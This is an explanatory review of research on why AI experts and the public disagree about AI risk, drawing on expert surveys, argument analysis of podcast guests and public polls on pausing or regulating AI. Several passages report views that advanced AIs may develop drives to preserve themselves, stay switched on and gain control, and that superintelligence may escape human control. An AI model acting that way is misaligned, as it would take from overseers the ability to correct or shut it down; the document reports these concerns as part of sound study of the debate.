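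Their defenders can reply that people with much less at stake reach similar conclusions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, argued in 2025 against policies that concentrate AI in a few hands, and preferred to make society more resilient to misuse. Hinton is similar evidence for the other side, since he left a well-paid post at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. The companies' own sacrifices are weaker evidence. Meta delayed Muse and OpenAI paused some of its training, but a firm that fears lawsuits would do the same as one that fears catastrophe.

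People who distrust the laboratories disagree about whether to regulate them. Sacks told the companies that if they feared superintelligence they could simply agree not to build it, and that demanding regulation first looked like "blackmail". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's power just as much, but agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and so doesn't think the industry should police itself.

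## Why do experts who know the same facts disagree?

Experts disagree even when they review the evidence together, so self-interest can't explain the whole dispute. Yoshua Bengio led dozens of experts in writing the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) for a group of governments. After months of work on the same studies, they wrote that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", including what general-purpose AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger.

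Researchers have looked for the source of these disagreements mainly by asking experts what they believe or by analyzing arguments that experts have made in public.

### Tool or agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

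The answers fell into two patterns. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The other pattern is the "uncontrollable agent" view that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that researchers should take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

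Although 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least roughly a fifth agreed with both. An engineer can think that her colleagues should consider a danger and also that newspapers exaggerate it, so the 77 per cent figure is weaker evidence of alarm than it sounds.

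Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

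Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish that, because the worry may have come first and given people a reason to read about AI safety. A worried friend or a job at a safety organization could also lead to both. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to conclude that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

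Field's recruitment method makes the link even harder to interpret. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some LinkedIn contacts. About 10 per cent replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also paid for the survey, and such fellows know the vocabulary of AI safety and share its concerns.

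The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Among the roughly 25 participants who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. If all seven safety researchers were in the first group, removing them would raise its figure to a little over 20 per cent. So they could account for part of the gap but probably not most of it.

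One part of the survey could test cause and effect because Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and the warnings had much the same effect as the *Wired* article.

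Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With answers this spread out, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation. The test was more sensitive than that because it compared each person's answers before and after the reading, but it could still have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

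### Where the arguments part

For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) collected nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. The researchers used language models to summarize each guest's views on the effects of AI and break each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them.

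A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid. For example, the missing premise in "AI will soon outsmart us, so we should stop building it" is that something smarter than us would be dangerous.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They kept the 7,526 pairs that the models classified as incompatible. For each of these, they used the models to find premises that contradicted each other and to assess whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers resolved a different one. A contradiction that would remain is a "root" disagreement.

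| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The small remainder concerns definitions. The last column is needed to interpret the others, because people mention so many facts that they would clash over them fairly often for that reason alone. Facts caused about half as many root disagreements as their share of the conversation would predict, and forecasts caused more than twice as many.

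For example, Field cites estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from Yann LeCun, who puts it at less than 1 per cent, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, who puts it at 99 per cent.

LeCun argues that AI will get smarter gradually. Engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and can add guardrails as they go, much as they made jet engines safe through decades of adjustment. He adds that many groups will have AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. He concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable.

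Yampolskiy concludes that permanently controlling a superintelligence is an effectively unsolvable problem, and compares it to building a perpetual motion machine. He says it would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, while the software rewrote itself and dealt with hostile people. He argues that testing can never make us certain the system is safe, and that after an existential catastrophe there would be no chance to try again.

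In the models' analysis, the two men disagree on seven points, three of which are underlying disagreements. The first is a forecast about whether AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third, which the models labelled factual, is whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no recovery. The other four, such as whether better AI is automatically safer, supposedly depend on the forecast. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable.

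This map is helpful, but some of its labels are doubtful. Whether past countermeasures are a guide to future disasters is hardly a plain question of fact. Agreeing that progress will be gradual would also settle less than the models imply, because Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve slowly and still insist that no test can prove a self-modifying system safe. The two conclusions may be partly compatible, since airlines manage the risk of crashes without being able to guarantee that no plane will ever crash. Yampolskiy would reply that humanity can't survive even one AI catastrophe, which suggests that the disagreement depends more on whether humanity could recover from a disaster than on how fast AI improves.

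A single podcast is also a narrow source. Fridman chooses his guests, and many are executives or commentators rather than researchers. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a talkative guest can appear in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this repetition in their margins of error. The excess of causal disagreements, for example, could be from about 6 to 17 percentage points.

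Relying on language models adds errors that are harder to measure. Two doctoral students compared 200 of the extracted arguments with the summaries they came from and accepted 196 without reservation. But language models had also written those summaries, and the students checked only the extraction, not the later judgements about which clashes were roots and what kind each was. The percentages in the table depend on those judgements.

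The method is most likely to miss values, since speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unsaid. The researchers respond that the models recovered these premises, and that a separate project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes. This makes the general pattern believable, but not the exact figures. The pattern applies only to opinions about the danger, however. Asking how much danger to accept for the sake of new medicines would probably reveal more disagreement over values.

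### How worried are researchers?

Large surveys show a wide spread of forecasts, as we would expect if experts disagree mostly about what will happen. Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average to about 18 per cent.

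The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 51 per cent of respondents gave an answer of 10 per cent or higher, so the median would have been lower if a couple of dozen of them had answered below 10 per cent.

Non-response is a bigger problem. AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 10 per cent replied. In a discussion of the survey's previous edition, reprinted with *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. If their true share of the field is *p*, they would make up 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*) of the answers. So if 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or higher, about 26 per cent of the field would still hold that view.

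The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in an earlier edition of the survey and regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never explained how AI would cause extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes got similar answers. This addresses the concern that one oddly worded question produced the result, but not van Erven's complaint, because none of the wordings told respondents which mechanism to consider.

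On other subjects, the answers depended heavily on the wording. The researchers thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Experts, like the citizens in Zaller's model, seem to put together an answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

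Experts can also take extinction seriously while worrying more about other things. Portfolio notes that 83 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern.

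The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) shows how widely the experts disagreed in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

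The harms experts predict also depend on how fast they expect AI to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52 per cent higher if AI advanced rapidly than if it advanced slowly. Two experts could therefore agree on how AI helps criminals and still predict different losses because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

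### The same risk, different laws

Suppose three researchers each see a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. One thinks mandatory yearly audits would catch many dangerous models and cut the chance to 6 per cent. Another doubts that auditors would know what to look for, so she expects it to stay at 10. The third fears that audits would slow careful companies and let careless ones abroad take the lead, raising it to 12. They therefore disagree about whether to require audits, even though they agree on the current risk. A colleague who puts the chance at only 1 per cent might still support audits if he thought they could halve it at little expense.

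Real researchers show the same split. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Since 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, at least one researcher in seven must have seen that much danger without choosing a slower pace. Some may expect AI to cure diseases that kill people now, or think delay would help a less careful developer.

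People who work on the technology also draw different lessons from similar fears. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks. Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more but stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50 per cent and thinks companies could stop without waiting for their rivals.

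Values matter more at this stage than they did in the podcast arguments about extinction. Koçak and colleagues compared OpenAI's Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, which evidence could eventually settle. Employment statistics won't settle their other disagreement, which is about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those who lose out.

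Experts also differ in how much danger they will accept. Two officials could agree on how large a risk is but tolerate different levels of it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey.

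Surveys find that experts agree most broadly on requests that don't commit anyone to a law. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 47 per cent of machine learning researchers in 2016 wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, and its own later survey found 68 per cent. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more safety research. Experts also broadly agree on who should act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds, participants assigned the most responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

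They also judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The study's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so someone could agree with this estimate without fearing extinction, even though it sounds close to the extinction figures.

Questions about government action divide researchers more. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked only about future AI systems that might have feelings or other experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI researchers' average support was 0.79 for developers putting safeguards in place now, but −0.09 for governments passing regulation now. They firmly opposed the idea that governments should never regulate such systems (−1.17). Many seem to want precautions now but not yet a law.

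Surveys on slowing AI development are newer and smaller. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* emphasizes that nearly 40 per cent of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey, but reports that more than half wanted to either slow or stop development. Even a random sample of 103 people could be off by 10 percentage points, so a comparison with AI Impacts' 34 per cent is not enough to show that researchers have changed their minds.

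### Experts and the public

According to Portfolio, a Pew Research Center study published in 2025 found that 56 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. Yet in the same study, more than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. An expert can expect AI to do a lot of good and want strict rules for that reason.

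The public expects a worse outcome from AI than experts do, even though it expects the technology to be weaker. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For instance, the experts thought generative AI would assist 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10 per cent.

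On the question of AI with feelings, the public averaged 0.81 in favour of regulating now, compared with −0.09 for researchers. Researchers may know more about how laws could go wrong for their field, or they may just dislike being regulated. The averages fit both explanations. People who expect AI to be harmful are also less likely to choose a career in it, so some of the gap between experts and the public probably existed before the experts entered the field.

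### Employers, disciplines and peers

People who work in industry tend to be less worried, though the evidence is thin. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to reach pessimistic conclusions. In Field's survey, industry professionals agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But they were also the least likely to think that safety work slows progress and wastes time, which suggests they don't simply resent safety research.

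A salary may shape experts' opinions, or experts may choose employers who already share their opinions. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. A salary can also affect what experts are willing to say. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). If he is right, their public statements understate their concern. Critics usually accuse AI companies of the opposite, exaggerating the danger to advertise their products.

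Neither source can show what most laboratory staff think. Coxon describes conversations that nobody else can check, and Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and overrepresented members of safety teams. The big surveys don't show it either. AI Impacts draws its sample from published papers, and the leading companies now publish less, so it probably underrepresents the people closest to frontier models.

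OpenAI and Anthropic may also have different cultures. Coxon, who worked at both, thinks many people at OpenAI haven't grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but feel "locked in a race", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Training also seems to matter, because it influences which comparisons come naturally to experts. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which starts from the limits of very advanced systems. LeCun's comparison to jet engines fits the engineering approach, and Yampolskiy's comparison to a perpetual motion machine fits the philosophical one. But, as in Field's survey, cause and effect are hard to separate, because students who already like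 thought experiments may be drawn to AI safety.

Peers clearly affect when people speak. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, researchers at several laboratories had also issued warnings. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Some of these people may have held their views for years and only then felt free to express them. To tell whether peers also affect what people believe, researchers would need to know what each person thought before the colleague spoke up.

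### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton gave a technical reason for changing his mind in 2023. He had long assumed that artificial neural networks would improve as they became more like the brain, and that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Then he noticed that the largest language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but knew far more than any one person. He concluded that their learning method might be better than the brain's. Unlike brains, thousands of copies of a digital model can also each learn something different and share it at once by copying the numbers that encode it.

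Hinton's change of mind therefore began with a belief about how learning works, which led to his forecast. He is still unsure how bad the danger is. According to International Business Times, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Bengio attributes his change of mind more to timing. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 he came to think it might take only a few years. He now worries most about systems that act by themselves rather than just answer questions. In a 2023 essay, he also said he had taken so long to worry about the risks partly because researchers find it painful to think that their life's work could do harm.

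These accounts may not be fully reliable, since people often forget what formed their opinions and supply reasons afterwards. But both men changed their views against their professional interests, and their reasons match the kinds of premise on which Koçak and colleagues found the most disagreement.

Hinton and LeCun saw the same models and drew different conclusions. Hinton took the models' knowledge as a sign of how well they learn. LeCun thinks they lack the kind of learning that matters, so to him a more fluent model is little evidence that dangerous machines are near.

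It is hard to say how typical Hinton and Bengio are, because a famous scientist who becomes frightened of his own invention is more likely to make news than one who gradually becomes less worried. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so the rise in its median from 5 to 10 per cent could mean that individual researchers changed their minds, that newcomers to the field were more worried, or that worried researchers became more likely to respond.

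## What does the public want, and how much depends on the question?

Most people have thought about AI policy far less than the researchers in those surveys, so question wording may affect their answers even more. In mid-September 2026, two pollsters questioned Americans within a week of each other. One found that nearly half wanted to pause work on more powerful AI, and the other found that very few wanted to stop it. Both can be right, because the first asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on, while the second also offered slowing down as an option.

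### Polls that seem to ask the same thing

Gallup found one of the largest majorities for caution in a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that, given two options, 80 per cent chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

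That answer is more believable because the sponsor had little to gain from it. But the question was about maintaining rules, which implied that they already existed, though Congress had passed none for frontier models. It also combined safety with data security, so someone worried about her bank details would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

Four polls from September and October 2026 asked different questions about AI. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked about the pace of AI development, and 64 per cent of adults said it was too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Public First, polling for Politico, asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already good enough, and continuing, for large benefits. In the United States, 48 per cent chose the pause (The Blaze, 2026, *Poll*). CBS News' *Will AI harm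 humans?* (2026) describes a survey in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the pollster Ipsos asked about the government, and two-thirds said it was doing too little to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

| Pollster and sponsor | Dates and sample | What people chose between | Result |
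|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, for SCSP | 2025, US adults | Keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or the fastest development even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Public First, for Politico | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | Pausing to reduce risks, or continuing for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov, for CBS News | September 16–18, 2026; 2,051 adults | Different speeds of development, including a complete stop | Mostly slow down, very few stop |
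| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 9–13, 2026; 2,545 adults | Whether the federal government does enough to regulate AI | Two-thirds not enough, 22% about right |

People can say AI is moving too fast without wanting any particular remedy. Someone might think it is moving too fast for schools to adapt, for example, and want better schools. That may be why the complaint is so common however pollsters phrase it. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that six in ten registered voters said in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In May, 71 per cent of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said development was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

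The pause question is harder to answer, and more people said they didn't know. In the Politico poll, 16 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters and 13 per cent of Kamala Harris's gave that response. The overall figure was 22 per cent, so it must have been higher than that among people who had voted for neither. They are probably the people who follow politics least, and Converse would probably have expected more of them to say they didn't know.

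Support for caution also depends on how a poll presents its drawbacks. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Support for caution was weaker when people had to accept that they might fall behind than when the question mentioned China only as a reason to hurry.

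Gallup did not ask its respondents to make that choice. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have wanted both that lead and the rules.

### Eight ways to ask about oversight

Asking several versions of a question in one survey helps isolate the effect of wording, because polls by different firms also differ in their samples and dates. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) takes this approach, asking 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways in June 2026. The institute calls its work independent, but it advocates regulation of advanced AI.

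| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
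| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national security testing | 59% | 23% |

A majority favored regulation in every version of the question. But the eight questions differed in the policies they described as well as in their wording, so the 19-point gap between the highest and lowest figures doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The highest figure is also partly due to an unappealing alternative. "No regulation" meant that users alone would be responsible for illegal activity, and even people who dislike regulation may not want to free AI companies from all responsibility.

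The same survey contains a cleaner test, in which the wording of a ban on a local data centre stayed the same but the alternative changed. 57 per cent chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with safety requirements and job protections.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems varied even more with the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66 to 21. Anyone whose first choice is a ban should choose it over both alternatives, so it can be the first choice of at most 21 per cent. At least 42 per cent must therefore have preferred a ban to no regulation but not to mandatory standards. Advocates and opponents of a ban could each quote an accurate figure from this survey to support their position.

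The institute's methods are better than those of many advocacy groups. It publishes its questions in full and usually states the case against regulation. It is less careful in presenting its results. In one heading, it claims that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65 per cent support among Republicans, although the same report gives 61 per cent for government-led standards.

Its respondents came from online panels that people join to take surveys, so self-selection is another problem. The institute points out that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023, but YouGov also relies on people who sign up, so the two could share the same bias.

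### Agreeing, abstaining and sitting in the middle

The highest figure in the institute's survey is the 86 per cent who agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60 per cent of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, but 57 per cent of another random group agreed with the reverse statement. The off-switch question also didn't mention any drawbacks or say how it would be done, so people had little to disagree with.

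Mentioning experts in a question about AI can prompt the same kind of agreement. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67 per cent in favour of a pause, 19 points more than Politico found a year later. Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause", and the pause would last only until stronger regulations were in place. It didn't mention any benefits people would give up. Politico's question didn't mention experts, and it described what further development might bring. Some of the difference could still come from the samples or changes in opinion over the year.

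Separate questions can also produce majorities for policies that conflict. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until it is proven safe. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third supported both policies. They may have understood both as general calls for caution.

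Leaving out a "not sure" option also raises support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The survey offered two levels of support and two of opposition, but no "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute included one and found 71 per cent support for mandatory testing. Among those who took a side in the institute's survey, support was 85 per cent, so the missing option could explain most of the gap.

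Elsewhere in the same survey, Verasight let people say they were unsure, and many did. A third said they didn't know enough to judge why AI companies propose regulations. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide whether a model was safe, 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Respondents agreed almost unanimously on independent review, but many knew little about an actual dispute over safety. As in the studies that followed Converse, people's general leanings look much firmer than their opinions on particular issues.

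Offering a middle option also changes the results. Gallup (2026) found that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, 9 per cent thought the opposite and 52 per cent thought it did equal amounts of both. When the ABC poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society, 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good. A journalist could therefore report that most Americans think AI is bad, or that most think it does as much good as harm. If the two polls measured the same opinions, most people in Gallup's middle group would choose "good" if they had to pick a side. But hardly any of them would call AI extremely good for society, since only 2 per cent in the ABC poll did, compared with 17 per cent who called it extremely bad.

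The figures for extinction also look inconsistent, mostly because they count different answers. Politico reported that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity, but that includes the 26 per cent who called the risk "moderate". Without them the figure is 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent in the ABC poll who saw a high risk of extinction.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

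Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both commissioned polls in the summer of 2024 and got very different results. The AI Policy Institute described a law that would make developers of advanced AI run safety tests and hold them liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken proper precautions. In July, 59 per cent of the Californians it surveyed were in favour and 20 per cent were against.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, said in its poll question that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI. It added that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed state bureaucrats, and that companies might move jobs out of California. Only 28 per cent of respondents supported the bill, and 46 per cent opposed it.

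Both descriptions were slanted. The institute's mentioned the danger but not the costs. The Chamber's was worse because it was misleading about who would pay. A small start-up was unlikely to train a model costing more than $100 million, and the bill no longer included the agency when the legislature passed it.

In early August, the institute wrote a question with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. The question included arguments from both sides, and 65 per cent supported the bill while 25 per cent opposed it. More people took a side than in July, but support among those who did hardly changed, from 75 per cent in July to 72 per cent in August.

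Opponents of the bill could no longer attribute its lead to the question's wording, but they could still argue that spending a minute on a fair summary is nothing like a campaign, in which people hear one side's advertisements for months and may never hear the other's.

### Taking a proposal apart

When people choose between two bills, it is hard to know which features they liked. A voter might prefer a government safety rule to a voluntary industry scheme because she wants safety, because she distrusts companies, or both. A conjoint experiment can separate these reasons. Researchers create many imaginary proposals by picking each feature at random, then ask people to choose between two at a time. Because the features vary independently, safety proposals come from governments and companies equally often. If people choose safety proposals more often than others, the proposals' purpose must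 be the reason.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The eight possible proposals differed in whether they would strengthen technological innovation or people's safety against AI harms, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, which produced about 128,000 choices.

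Safety proposals won 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Because one proposal in every pair had to win, safety proposals won about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in three out of seven pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, it must have won about 60 per cent of the time.

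That is a clear win, but the margin is much larger in ordinary polls. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of American voters wanted AI rules to put protecting the public first, while 19 per cent wanted them to put innovation first. One reason for the difference is that people in the conjoint experiment had other features to weigh. Someone who cared most about keeping companies out of rule-making might choose a government plan that favoured innovation over an industry plan that favoured safety. The researchers also kept inattentive respondents in the main analysis, and people who click at random pull every result towards 50 per cent. The experiment also averaged results across seven countries, and people in some of them are much keener on innovation than Americans are.

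The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People slightly preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones. They rated every kind of proposal above the midpoint between opposition and support, even an industry-written plan to promote innovation.

None of this was about frontier models in particular. Protecting workers from surveillance is a much more familiar idea than testing a model for its ability to help build a weapon. The study is therefore better evidence of the kind of AI rules people like in general than of support for a law like California's.

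### Other countries

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in Brazil, South Africa and especially India. In China it was small enough that chance could explain it. Lundgren and Tallberg found even more variation in who people wanted to write the rules. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. They suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less able to govern complicated technology.

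Five of the seven countries favoured international rules. Of the two leading AI powers, China preferred national rules and the United States was evenly divided. Fox News asked American voters directly and found a similar split, with 51 per cent for coordinating with other countries and 49 per cent for acting alone. Two very different methods produced this result, so it is probably reliable. But the AI Policy Institute found 55 per cent for coordinating safety standards with allies and 26 per cent against. Some Americans who don't want to coordinate with "other countries" may be thinking of China.

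Politico's poll put the pause question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1 to 50.8 per cent, and support for continuing from 30.6 to 39.8 per cent, according to Irtafax (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. It also says that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but its own figures put support at barely half in Britain and below half in Germany.

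Digi24 also reports that majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind others for a safer approach. Spain would give up less by doing so than the United States, which is ahead. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Trump voters said the United States shouldn't give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

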